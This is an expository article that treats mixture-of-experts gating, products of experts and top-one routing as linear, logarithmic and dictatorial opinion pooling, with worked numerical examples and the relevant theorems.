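# Mixture, product and top-one gating as linear, logarithmic and dictatorial opinion pooling

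## What pooling functions and gating networks are

Opinion pooling combines several probability distributions about one question into a single distribution. Statisticians and philosophers have worked on it since at least the 1960s, mostly with human experts in mind. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) describe a climate panel whose three members put the chance of a certain rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and ask what probability the panel as a whole should report.

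The same problem arises in machine learning when an engineer has several trained models and needs a single prediction. Often another network, called the gate, sets each model's weight for each input. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) treats "opinion pooling", "ensemble learning" and "mixture of experts" as labels for one problem. The two fields still developed separate vocabularies, so translating between them requires exact definitions.

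### Experts, profiles and pooling functions

A probability distribution P over a finite set of outcomes, exactly one of which will turn out to be true, assigns each outcome y a non-negative number P(y), and these numbers sum to one. The outcomes might be the possible next words of a text. An event, such as "the next word is a verb", is a set of outcomes, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

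An expert is a component model that assigns a probability to each possible outcome, given an input. The word implies no skill: a badly trained expert is still an expert. The profile is the list of the experts' distributions on one question, (P₁, …, Pₙ), and a pooling function F is a rule that turns every profile into one probability distribution. The definition asks for very little else. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, even list a "dogmatic" pooling function, which returns the same fixed distribution no matter what the experts assign. (They work with continuous quantities, where integrals replace the sums used here. Most results carry over, though some come out stronger or different.)

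The best-known pooling function is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average:

P(y) = w₁P₁(y) + w₂P₂(y) + … + wₙPₙ(y)

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. With equal weights the climate panel reports 0.5.

The logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, takes a weighted geometric average instead:

P(y) = c · P₁(y)^w₁ · P₂(y)^w₂ · … · Pₙ(y)^wₙ

Again the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The constant c rescales the result, because geometric averages of several distributions generally sum to less than one. The rule is called logarithmic because log P(y) is a weighted average of the experts' log probabilities, plus a constant. If an expert with positive weight assigns an outcome probability zero, its pooled probability is also zero. If every outcome is assigned zero by at least one such expert, no probability remains to rescale. Koliander and colleagues therefore restrict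 the rule to profiles in which every probability is positive.

The multiplicative pool is similar to the logarithmic pool, but gives each expert's distribution an exponent of one instead of a weight. It multiplies these distributions together with a fixed calibrating distribution and rescales the result. If the calibrating distribution is uniform, it cancels, and the pool is the rescaled product of the experts' distributions.

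Dictatorship is the simplest of the lot:

P(y) = Pₖ(y), with the same expert k for every profile

Dictatorial pooling is a linear pool with wₖ = 1 and every other weight at zero. Koliander and colleagues remark that one would not normally expect it to be a good choice, and much of the literature rules it out by axiom. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes a case where it seems fine. The head of an intelligence organisation reads every report, each officer reads only some, and all of them started from the same prior beliefs, so the head already has all the information the officers could contribute.

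### Gates and three ways to combine experts

A gate is the function that reads the input x and gives each expert its weight. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, built theirs as a neural network with one output unit per expert. Unit i computes a score sᵢ, which may be any real number, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

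Exponentiation makes every term positive and the division makes the results sum to one, so the gᵢ meet the conditions on pooling weights. With two experts, equal scores give weights of 0.5 each, and a lead of 1.39 for one expert gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Classifiers and language models also usually end in a softmax, which turns the unnormalized scores of the outcomes, the logits, into probabilities. Apart from rounding, a softmax never gives an outcome zero probability, so experts that end in one satisfy the positivity condition of the logarithmic pool.

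A soft mixture averages the experts' predictions, weighting expert i by the gate's output gᵢ. This average is the linear pool, and it is also the distribution of outcomes produced by choosing expert i with probability gᵢ and then drawing an outcome from that expert's distribution. Jacobs and Jordan interpreted their gate this way, assuming that one of several probabilistic rules had generated each training example and that gᵢ was the probability of rule i.

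A product of experts multiplies the experts' predicted probabilities, sometimes after raising each to a power, and rescales the result into a probability distribution. An outcome then needs a reasonable probability from every expert, whereas in a mixture a high probability from one expert can be enough.

Top-one routing gives all the weight to the expert with the highest gate score for the input. The other experts need not run, which saves computation. Sampling an expert according to the soft mixture's weights, by contrast, sometimes selects one with a lower score.

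| Way of combining | Prediction for outcome y | Pooling function | Condition for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mixture | g₁P₁(y) + … + gₙPₙ(y) | Linear pool | The gate weights predictions, not hidden vectors |
| Product | c · P₁(y)^g₁ · … · Pₙ(y)^gₙ | Logarithmic pool | The exponents sum to one; if each exponent equals one, the match is the multiplicative pool with a uniform calibrating distribution |
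| Top-one routing | Pₖ(y), where k has the highest score | Dictatorship | The input stays fixed; another input may bring another dictator |

Pooling theory normally fixes the weights in advance, whereas a gate sets new weights for each input. The table therefore applies to one input at a time. For a fixed input x, the gate's weights are constants, and the system behaves as a single pooling function that would combine any other experts' distributions using the same weights.

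### The example with outcomes A, B and C

Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, and two experts. Expert 1 assigns them probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and expert 2 assigns them (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Each expert's most probable outcome is the other's least probable, and both rank B second. The gate gives each expert a weight of one half.

The linear pool gives (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.35 for C. In the logarithmic pool, a weight of one half means taking a square root, so A gets √(0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.245, B gets √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.3, and C gets the same as A. These add up to about 0.79, and dividing each by that total gives the final probabilities.

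| Rule | A | B | C | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| Expert 2 alone | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | C |
| Linear pool | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | A and C tie |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | B |
| Plain product | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | B |
| Top-one routing | one of the first two rows | | | A or C |

Of the three rules, only the logarithmic pool ranks the compromise B first, and the plain product, which is the same calculation without the square roots, gives B a wider lead. The geometric average of two unequal numbers is always smaller than their arithmetic average, so A and C, on which the experts disagree, lose some probability. B loses none because both experts gave it 0.3, and rescaling then raises it above that value.

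In the linear pool, B stays at 0.30 whatever weights the gate assigns. A and C share the remaining 0.70, so one of them always has at least 0.35 and B never leads. In the logarithmic pool, B leads when expert 1's weight is between about 0.39 and 0.61. Outside that range, the first choice of the expert with more weight leads. Whether B should come first depends on why the experts disagree, which we cannot infer from these numbers.

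If A happens, the evidence favors expert 1, which gave A probability 0.6, over expert 2, which gave it only 0.1. An expert's responsibility is its weight after the evidence, which is proportional to its earlier weight times the probability it gave that evidence. This product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for expert 1 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for expert 2, so the responsibilities are about 0.86 and 0.14 after rescaling to sum to 1. In Jacobs and Jordan's system, each training example moves the gate's weights toward the responsibilities, and each expert learns from the example in proportion to its own responsibility.

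### How the two literatures met

Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to Stone (1961), or even to Laplace. Stone considered a group that must make a decision together and agrees on how good each result would be, but not on the probabilities. He proposed averaging the members' distributions and choosing the decision with the highest expected utility under the average. By 1986 the subject was large enough for a critical survey with an annotated bibliography, Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions*.

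The mixture of experts came from a different concern, that one network trained on several subtasks learns slowly because the subtasks interfere with one another. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed dividing the work among separate small networks and having a gate learn the division. Earlier systems had blended the experts' output vectors and measured the error of the blend, so each expert learned to cancel the error the others left, and many experts ended up contributing to every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead imagined that the gate picks a single expert at random. In their simulations, they trained the system to raise the probability of the correct output under the resulting mixture.

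They tried it on four vowels spoken by 75 people, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Each expert could draw only one straight boundary between classes. To classify a sound, the system averaged the experts' distributions over the classes, using the gate's weights, and took the most probable class. That average is a linear pool, though they didn't call it one. Mixtures of four and eight experts got 90% of the test cases right. Ordinary networks of roughly matching size did equally well but needed about twice as many passes through the data (averaging 2,209 and 2,435, against 1,124 and 1,083 for the mixtures). In every simulation, all but two or three experts finished with gate weights of practically zero.

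One of the same researchers made the connection to pooling explicit. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) reviewed the statistical techniques for a machine-learning readership under two headings, the linear opinion pool and the supra-Bayesian approach. In the supra-Bayesian approach, a decision maker treats the experts' distributions as data and uses them to update a prior with Bayes' rule. The main difficulty, in Jacobs's view, is that experts' opinions usually depend on one another, so dependent experts may provide no more information than a smaller number of independent ones. This difficulty applies to networks trained on the same data at least as much as to human panels.

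Multiplication came a little later. *Selecting Weighting Factors in Logarithmic Opinion Pools* had brought the logarithmic pool to neural networks in 1997, as a way to weight existing experts. In *Products of Experts*, Hinton (1999) wanted to train the experts together, so that each could specialize in one constraint while the others covered the rest. In a model of sentences, one expert might check that the tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. Hinton acknowledged the debt to logarithmic opinion pools, citing Genest and Zidek, but his basic formula has no weights, so it corresponds to the multiplicative pool.

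### Properties that a pooling function may have

No known pooling function suits every purpose, so theorists list properties that a good one might have and work out which functions have them. Two of these properties concern the order of operations.

The marginalization property requires that merging outcomes and pooling give the same result in either order. Let M be the operation that merges some outcomes into one and adds up their probabilities. The requirement is

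M[F(P₁, …, Pₙ)] = F(M[P₁], …, M[Pₙ])

In the example, M might merge B and C into "not A". Expert 1's distribution becomes (0.6, 0.4) and expert 2's becomes (0.1, 0.9). The property requires that pooling these two-outcome distributions give the same result as pooling the original ones and then merging. Elkin and Pettigrew note that this is equivalent to eventwise independence, which means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts give to that event. For a classifier, this means that splitting the label "cat" into breeds should not change the pooled probability of "cat".

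External Bayesianity requires that updating on evidence that all experts share and pooling give the same result in either order. If E is the event that everyone learns, and P(· | E) is the distribution P after conditioning on E, the formula is

F(P₁(· | E), …, Pₙ(· | E)) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(· | E)

Suppose the experts learn that C is false. Expert 1 moves to about (0.67, 0.33, 0) and expert 2 to (0.25, 0.75, 0). Pooling these updated distributions should give the same result as pooling the original ones and then updating on the same information. Stewart and Ojea Quintana credit this condition to Madansky (1964) in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*. Koliander and colleagues state it more generally, for evidence that makes some outcomes more or less likely without excluding any. Each expert then multiplies its distribution by the same likelihood function and rescales.

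Elkin and Pettigrew use the example of a court to show why it matters whether pooling and updating commute. The court wants to know how probable a company's board, as a body, thought it was that a product would injure someone. If pooling and updating do not commute, the answer depends on which the court does first, and the verdict might too.

A third property, independence preservation, requires the pool to treat two events as independent whenever every expert does. This property is more contentious, and Dietrich and List ask why a group should preserve an independence that is a numerical coincidence and reflects no insight into what causes what.

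The formula for external Bayesianity uses the same pooling function F on both sides, so any weights in F stay fixed while the experts update. A gate that moves its weights toward the responsibilities after each piece of evidence uses a different F after the update.

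## Soft gating of predictions as linear pooling

A soft mixture of n experts predicts an outcome y from an input x by the formula

P(y | x) = g₁(x)P₁(y | x) + g₂(x)P₂(y | x) + … + gₙ(x)Pₙ(y | x)

For a fixed input x, soft gating is exactly the linear pool with weights wᵢ = gᵢ(x), provided the gate's weights depend only on the input. If they also depended on the experts' predictions, for example by giving more weight to the more confident expert, they would differ between profiles and the rule would no longer be linear.

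A gate can do much more than fixed weights can because it varies the weights across inputs. In *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the two for experts that each return the same number for every input. Averaging these constants with fixed weights only gives another constant. With a softmax gate whose scores are linear functions of the input, enough of these experts can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes. At any single input, the mixture is still an average, so its probability for an outcome lies between the lowest and the highest that the experts gave.

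### Drawing one expert at random

The same formula describes a lottery that draws one expert using the gate's probabilities, then draws an outcome from that expert's distribution. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this random dictatorship, since a single randomly chosen expert settles the outcome.

According to *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, one disadvantage of linear pooling is that no expert can veto an outcome. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, expert 1 gives C a probability of 0.1 and the pool gives it 0.35. If expert 1 lowered its probability to zero, the pool would still give C 0.30, because the lottery can select expert 2.

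The lottery also explains why linear pools fail to preserve independence. Suppose two equally weighted experts both consider events X and Y independent. Expert 1 gives each event probability 0.9, and expert 2 gives each 0.1. The linear pool then gives each event probability 0.5, but it gives both occurring together (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, where independence would require 0.25. In the lottery, a single draw selects the expert for both events. If X happens, expert 1 was probably drawn, so Y becomes more likely too.

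Whether this is a fault depends on what the weights represent. If they express uncertainty about which expert's rule generates the data, as Jacobs and Jordan assumed, then X is evidence about Y, and the pool should connect them. If the weights are only a compromise between two parties, the pool has introduced a correlation that neither party believes in. But this is not a reason to replace averaging with another standard rule, because every non-dictatorial logarithmic or multiplicative pool also breaks some independence on which the experts agree, as Dietrich and List note.

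### Eventwise independence and merging outcomes

Eventwise independence, under which the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for it, means that there is a function D such that, for every event A and every profile,

F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(A) = D(A, P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A))

Despite its name, the condition has nothing to do with independence preservation.

A linear pool meets the requirement, since its probability for A is the average of the experts' probabilities for A. It therefore has the marginalization property. In the example, if A and B are merged into one outcome, expert 1 gives it 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and expert 2 gives it 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which average to 0.65. Pooling first gives 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B, which also add to 0.65.

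Each of the two properties implies the other. If we merge everything outside an event A into "not A", the merged profile contains only the experts' probabilities for A. If pooling this profile gives A the same probability as pooling the original one, the pooled probability of A can depend only on the experts' probabilities for A. Conversely, a rule that uses only those probabilities gives A the same value however finely we divide the remaining outcomes.

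Dietrich and List see two practical advantages in this. A panel can work through its events one at a time, without considering the whole distribution. And no one can change the panel's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of events or removing it.

### Why only averages remain

A second condition, unanimity preservation, requires the pool to return any distribution that all the experts share. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, with at least three outcomes, linear pools are the only pooling functions that satisfy both conditions on every possible profile. Dietrich and List call this surprising, because eventwise independence alone seems to put almost no restriction on D.

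The proof is short. Let a be the list of the experts' probabilities for outcome A, and b the list for outcome B. The pooled probabilities have to add up, so

D(A or B, a + b) = D(A, a) + D(B, b)

With a third outcome to take up the remainder, a and b can vary freely, provided that no expert's two numbers exceed one in total. Now suppose all experts hold the same distribution and it gives B zero. By unanimity the pool gives B zero too, so D(B, b) = 0 whenever b consists of zeros. Putting zeros for b in the equation shows that D treats "A or B" exactly as it treats A. Putting zeros for a shows that it treats "A or B" exactly as it treats B. All outcomes therefore share a single function, which can be written D(a), and

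D(a + b) = D(a) + D(b)

A function that is additive in this way and never negative must be a weighted sum, w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ, with non-negative weights. If all experts give A probability one, then by unanimity the pooled probability is also one, so the weights sum to one.

With two outcomes the proof fails, because a determines b. For example, if the outcomes are "rain" and "no rain", the pooled probability of rain could be the highest that any expert gives. This rule satisfies both conditions but is not an average. The theorem therefore does not cover classifiers with only two classes.

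For classifiers with three or more classes, the theorem allows a gate's weights to depend on the input but not on the outcome. This rules out trusting each expert on the outcomes it predicts best, which many engineers would find natural. Dietrich and List accept that such event-dependent weights are plausible, but the resulting probabilities need not sum to 1. In the example, if expert 1 is the specialist for A and expert 2 the specialist for C, then using each specialist's probability gives 0.6 for A and 0.6 for C. With the 0.3 that both experts assign to B, the total is 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 restores a probability distribution, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), but now the pooled probability of A depends on the experts' probabilities for B and C, and the pooled probability of B is 0.2 although both experts assign it 0.3.

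Koliander and colleagues show that without unanimity preservation, eventwise independence allows one extra term, a fixed distribution with a fixed weight. For example, an engineer might reserve 2% of the weight for the uniform distribution so that no outcome gets probability zero. If the same function D must be used for all events, the extra term is ruled out and only linear pools remain, even without unanimity preservation.

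### Objections to eventwise independence

The case for linear pooling rests heavily on eventwise independence, and the main argument for that condition is the democratic one that a group's view on an issue should depend on its members' views on that issue. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds of this sort but not on epistemic ones. This weakens the case for it in machine learning, where component models are not owed a fair say, and leaves only its practical advantages.

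Even among people, the condition is hard to defend for artificial combinations of events, because it requires a group to ignore what its members think about snow and about wind separately when determining its probability for "snow or wind". In response, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) drops the assumption that a group must assign a probability to every combination. A committee may care about a blizzard and about a rise in interest rates without caring about "a blizzard or a rise in interest rates". For a large class of these restricted lists of events, eventwise independence and suitable forms of unanimity still lead to linear pooling. Many other lists allow rules that treat every event alike but are not averages.

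Suppose three experts in an image tagger each give one probability that a photograph shows a dog and another that it was taken outdoors, and the system reports the median for each tag. Neither tag rules out the other, so any pair of probabilities is coherent, and the median respects unanimity. The same rule can fail for a classifier whose labels exclude one another. If each of the three experts is certain of a different label, the median for every label is zero. A classifier that ends in a single softmax assigns a probability to every set of its labels, including the artificial ones, so the exception for restricted lists does not apply to it.

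Another objection is that averaging may waste the information behind the experts' opinions. In *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, Romeijn (2020) approaches this by asking what someone who averages would have to believe. Suppose a person gives a statement probability r, learns that a peer gives it q, and moves to wq + (1 − w)r. Romeijn builds on a theorem of Genest and Schervish (1985), which specifies how likely the person must consider each possible q, if the statement is true and if it is false, for this move to be a Bayesian update on the peer's opinion. It follows that the person must expect q to equal r on average.

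Under some further assumptions, the weight w is the peer's "truth-conduciveness", the probability that the peer votes for the statement if it is true minus the probability that the peer votes for it if it is false. Suppose r is 0.5 and the peer answers only yes or no, saying yes with probability 0.8 if the statement is true and 0.2 if it is false. After a yes, the person's probability under Bayes' rule is 0.8. Averaging with w = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.8.

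This defense works best for one peer and one statement. With several advisers, an average cannot represent how their opinions depend on one another, and Romeijn reviews a series of results that raise further problems for linear pooling. Bradley (2018), for example, argued that if everyone starts from the same prior and the decision maker defers to each expert, then linear pooling is possible only when the experts all agree. Dawid and Mortera corrected and refined the argument a year later. Romeijn answers that a shared prior and full deference may be unrealistic assumptions. That seems fair, but linear pooling is then right only under particular beliefs about the experts, and a designer would have to check that those beliefs hold.

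### Fixed weights and new evidence

Linear pools with fixed weights also fail external Bayesianity. If the experts learn that C is false before pooling, their probabilities for A become 0.667 and 0.25, which average about 0.458, so B is more likely than A. Pooling first gives A 0.35 and B 0.30, and ruling out C then raises A to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.538, which makes A more likely than B.

| Procedure | Weights | A | B |
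|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, then rule out C | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.538 | 0.462 |
| Rule out C in each expert, then pool | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.458 | 0.542 |
| Rule out C in each expert, then pool with responsibilities | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.538 | 0.462 |

Programmers face this choice whenever they block forbidden outputs, such as illegal moves in a chess program. They can block the moves in each expert and average what is left, or average first and then block. With the same weights, the two programs will generally play differently.

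For two experts there is a simple formula for the discrepancy. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the probabilities that the experts gave to the evidence, and Q₁ and Q₂ their updated probabilities for A. Pooling first exceeds updating first by

w₁w₂(Z₁ − Z₂)(Q₁ − Q₂) / (w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂)

In the example, the discrepancy is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.417 / 0.65, or about 0.08. It vanishes if the experts found the evidence equally probable, if they agree about A afterwards, or if one of them has all the weight. Only the last condition holds for every profile and every piece of evidence, so a linear pool with fixed weights is externally Bayesian only if it is a dictatorship. Koliander and colleagues prove more generally that any pooling function that is both eventwise independent and externally Bayesian must be a dictatorship.

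Dietrich and List point out that if the order matters, someone who controls when the group receives a piece of information can steer the group's opinion. But the example also suggests that the problem comes from keeping the weights fixed. Expert 1 had given "not C" a probability of 0.9 and expert 2 only 0.4, so it would be odd to go on trusting them equally after such a result.

### Responsibilities restore the order

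The responsibilities after this evidence are proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for expert 1 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for expert 2, so they are about 0.69 and 0.31. Averaging the updated experts with these weights gives A a probability of 0.69 × 0.667 + 0.31 × 0.25, which is 0.538 again.

This works for any number of experts and any evidence. Let L(y) be the probability of the evidence if y is the true outcome. (When the evidence simply excludes C, L is one for A and B and zero for C.) Expert i gives the evidence a total probability of

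Zᵢ = the sum of Pᵢ(y)L(y) over all outcomes y

and its updated distribution is Qᵢ(y) = Pᵢ(y)L(y)/Zᵢ. It follows that Pᵢ(y)L(y) = ZᵢQᵢ(y). Now pool first and update afterwards. The result is

[w₁P₁(y)L(y) + … + wₙPₙ(y)L(y)] / [w₁Z₁ + … + wₙZₙ]

and substituting ZᵢQᵢ(y) in the numerator turns this into

r₁Q₁(y) + … + rₙQₙ(y), where rᵢ = wᵢZᵢ / (w₁Z₁ + … + wₙZₙ)

The rᵢ are the responsibilities, so the updated pool is the linear pool of the updated experts with the responsibilities as weights. If there are only two experts and they still assign different probabilities to some outcome, no other weights give the updated pool, because a weighted average of two different numbers equals a given value at only one weight. With three or more experts, other weights can give the same pool by coincidence.

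The repair requires new weights that can't be computed from the updated opinions alone. Expert 1's updated distribution, (0.667, 0.333, 0), no longer shows that the expert gave the evidence probability 0.9, and the responsibilities depend on that number. A system that continues pooling after it learns something therefore has to store its current weights as well as its experts, and revise both.

Responsibilities also affect how well a mixture trains. Jacobs and colleagues compared two measures of error for experts that output vectors. The first was the average squared distance between the experts' outputs and the correct output, weighted by the gate. The second was the negative logarithm of the probability the whole mixture gave the correct output, treating each expert's output as the center of a bell curve. Under the first measure, each training step pulls an expert toward the correct output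 in proportion to its gate weight times its distance from that output. Under the second, the responsibility replaces the gate weight.

Suppose two experts have equal gate weights and lie at distances 1.5 and 3 from the correct output. The first measure pulls the worse expert twice as hard as the better one. Under the second, the responsibilities are about 0.97 and 0.03, so the better expert is pulled about fifteen times as hard as the worse one. Early in training, this lets an expert that is slightly better on some kind of case take over those cases. Jacobs and colleagues found that the second measure performed better.

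### The gate that one joint distribution implies

A responsibility depends on evidence, and when the system has to predict y, the only evidence it has is the input. That can be enough if the experts also assign probabilities to inputs. Suppose expert i has a distribution Pᵢ(x) over inputs as well as its predictions Pᵢ(y | x), and that the experts have fixed weights wᵢ before anyone sees the input. The linear pool over pairs of inputs and outcomes is

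P(x, y) = w₁P₁(x)P₁(y | x) + … + wₙPₙ(x)Pₙ(y | x)

Conditioning on x means dividing by the pooled probability of x, which is w₁P₁(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x). The result is a gated mixture with

gᵢ(x) = wᵢPᵢ(x) / (w₁P₁(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x))

An expert thus gets more weight on an input that it considered likely, just as it would after any other evidence.

Xu, Jordan and Hinton, in *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts*, built a gate of this form, mainly to make training easier. They used the EM algorithm, which alternates between computing the responsibilities for each training example and refitting the model to them. With an ordinary softmax gate, the refitting can't be solved directly and needs its own loop. If each Pᵢ(x) is a bell curve, it can be solved directly, and the center of expert i's curve moves to the average of the training inputs, weighted by expert i's responsibilities. In a test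 with two experts, the new gate needed about 1.35 million arithmetic operations to converge, and the older one needed about 5.31 million.

They also used the gate to combine two already trained classifiers, a task that closely resembles classical opinion pooling. The classifiers alone got 89.2% and 92.7% of the test cases right, and the gated combination got 99.0%. Fixed weights would have kept each classifier's influence the same on every case.

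The Bayesian gate is also a softmax gate, with scores sᵢ = log wᵢ + log Pᵢ(x). Suppose the input is a single number and two experts have equal weights wᵢ and bell curves with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 and 2. Expert 1's score minus expert 2's is then 2 − 2x. The gate gives expert 1 a weight of 0.88 at x = 0, and the two experts get equal weight at x = 1. The difference in scores is linear in the input whenever the curves have equal width, as they do here, while unequal widths add a squared term. He and colleagues study both kinds of score and show that linear scores divide the inputs along straight boundaries, while quadratic scores allow curved ones.

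Fitting the inputs as well has a drawback. The original method trains the system only to predict y, whereas Xu and colleagues also train theirs to model x, so the two methods generally reach different solutions. An expert can also be good at one task and bad at the other. A model trained on hospital letters might predict the wording of a new letter very well but the diagnosis poorly. A Bayesian gate would give that model a large weight because of the wording, while a gate trained only on diagnoses could learn to give it a small one.

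### How much the joint distribution demands

The formula for the Bayesian gate looks restrictive, but if the system only ever predicts y from x, it excludes nothing. Take any gate at all, and choose any distribution m(x) over the inputs. Let wᵢ be the average of gᵢ(x) under m, and set

Pᵢ(x) = m(x)gᵢ(x) / wᵢ

Each Pᵢ sums to one, and wᵢPᵢ(x) = m(x)gᵢ(x). Because the gate's weights at x sum to one, the sum of wᵢPᵢ(x) over all experts is m(x), and dividing by it leaves gᵢ(x). An arbitrary gate is therefore the Bayesian gate of a joint distribution constructed to fit it. (An expert whose weight is zero everywhere can be left out.) For instance, if there are two equally common inputs and a gate gives expert 1 a weight of 0.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second, then w₁ is 0.55 and P₁ gives the first input a probability of 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73.

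This construction works because nobody has asked the experts what inputs they expect. The freedom disappears once the system also predicts parts of x. Split the input into an earlier part u and a later part v, and let the experts predict v from u. If the gate's weights after u are gᵢ(u), a single linear pool over everything that follows requires

gᵢ(u, v) proportional to gᵢ(u)Pᵢ(v | u)

The experts have now predicted v, so the gate must update its weights to the responsibilities that those predictions imply. A separately trained gate that takes both u and v as input won't necessarily make this update.

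In the running example, suppose the system first predicts whether C will happen and then, after learning that it will not, chooses between A and B. In the first step, it gives "not C" a probability of 0.65. If the gate keeps its weights at one half each, A gets 0.458 in the second step, so its probability over both steps is 0.65 × 0.458 ≈ 0.298. But the same system gives A 0.35 when it predicts all three outcomes at once. If the gate uses the responsibilities as weights, the two-step probability is 0.65 × 0.538 = 0.35, which matches the direct prediction.

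A system that always takes the two steps, and never answers the direct question, does not contradict itself. Its probabilities are about 0.298 for A, 0.352 for B and 0.35 for C, which form a valid distribution. But they are not a linear pool of the experts under any weights, because both experts give B exactly 0.30 and so every linear pool does too. The system gets 0.352 because it averages at each step. Language models can run into this whenever they generate text, because each word they generate becomes part of the input for the next.

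## Products of experts as logarithmic pooling

A logarithmic pool can keep the same weights as evidence arrives, whereas a linear pool needs new weights after each piece of evidence for its predictions to stay consistent. Averaging experts' logits and applying a softmax to the result is logarithmic pooling, so many machine-learning systems already use this rule under another name.

### Averaging logits

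Suppose expert i gives outcome y the logit zᵢ(y). Its probability for y is then exp(zᵢ(y))/Sᵢ, where Sᵢ is the sum of the exponentials over all outcomes. If we average the logits with weights wᵢ and exponentiate, we get

exp(w₁z₁(y) + … + wₙzₙ(y)) = [S₁P₁(y)]^w₁ · … · [SₙPₙ(y)]^wₙ

The factors S₁^w₁, …, Sₙ^wₙ are the same for every outcome, so they cancel when the softmax rescales the result, leaving the logarithmic pool. Averaging log probabilities gives the same answer, since an expert's log probabilities are its logits minus a constant. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, the log probabilities of A are −0.51 and −2.30, which average −1.41, and those of B are both −1.20. C has the same average as A, and the softmax returns 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31.

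Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, treat logit averaging and geometric pooling as the same method. They describe this method and probability averaging as the two common ways to combine an ensemble. Experiments have not settled which is better. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), logit averaging was more accurate than probability averaging on the CREMA-D benchmark at every ensemble size from two to eight. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports no consistent advantage when averaging repeated forecasts of the same question, but notes that the logit average is less affected by a failed run. For example, four forecasts of 0.95 and a failed run counted as 0.5 give 0.86 with probability averaging and 0.91 with logit averaging.

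"Logit" can also mean the log-odds of an outcome, log(p/(1 − p)). For a yes-or-no question, the two meanings lead to the same pool. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes geometric pooling of two reports as a sum of their log-odds, each weighted by one half. The equivalence fails with three or more outcomes. *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) emphasizes this because most work on these formulas considers only two. Averaging the log-odds of A, B and C separately gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.30 and 0.29, which add up to 0.88. Rescaling them gives 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, so B's lead almost disappears.

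### Why pooling and updating commute

As before, let L(y) be the probability of the evidence if y is the true outcome, Zᵢ the total probability that expert i gave the evidence, and Qᵢ(y) = Pᵢ(y)L(y)/Zᵢ the expert's updated distribution. Pooling the updated distributions gives, before rescaling,

Q₁(y)^w₁ · … · Qₙ(y)^wₙ = P₁(y)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(y)^wₙ · L(y)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) / (Z₁^w₁ · … · Zₙ^wₙ)

The denominator does not depend on y, so it cancels. The weights sum to one, so L(y) has exponent one, as it does if we pool first and then update. Both procedures therefore give the same distribution after rescaling, a property called external Bayesianity.

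In the example, ruling out C after pooling leaves 0.245 for A and 0.3 for B, which rescale to 0.45 and 0.55. If the experts rule out C first, their probabilities for A and B become (0.667, 0.333) and (0.25, 0.75). The geometric averages are √(0.667 × 0.25) ≈ 0.408 for A and √(0.333 × 0.75) = 0.5 for B, which also rescale to 0.45 and 0.55. The chess program will therefore play the same way whether it blocks illegal moves in each expert or in the pool.

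This test does not show why the weights have to sum to one, because when evidence only excludes outcomes, L(y) is zero or one, and raising it to any positive power changes nothing. The plain product, whose exponents sum to two here, also passes, giving A 0.4 in either order. The two pools differ when the evidence is graded. Suppose everyone learns something twice as probable under A as under B or C. The logarithmic pool then gives A 0.47 in either order. The plain product gives A 0.44 if we pool first but 0.62 if the experts update first, because it then counts the same evidence twice, once through each expert. Exponents that sum to less than one would undercount shared evidence. *Information from coincidences* (Balsubramani, 2026) describes contrastive decoding as a product with exponents 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so evidence that both language models have taken into account cancels completely.

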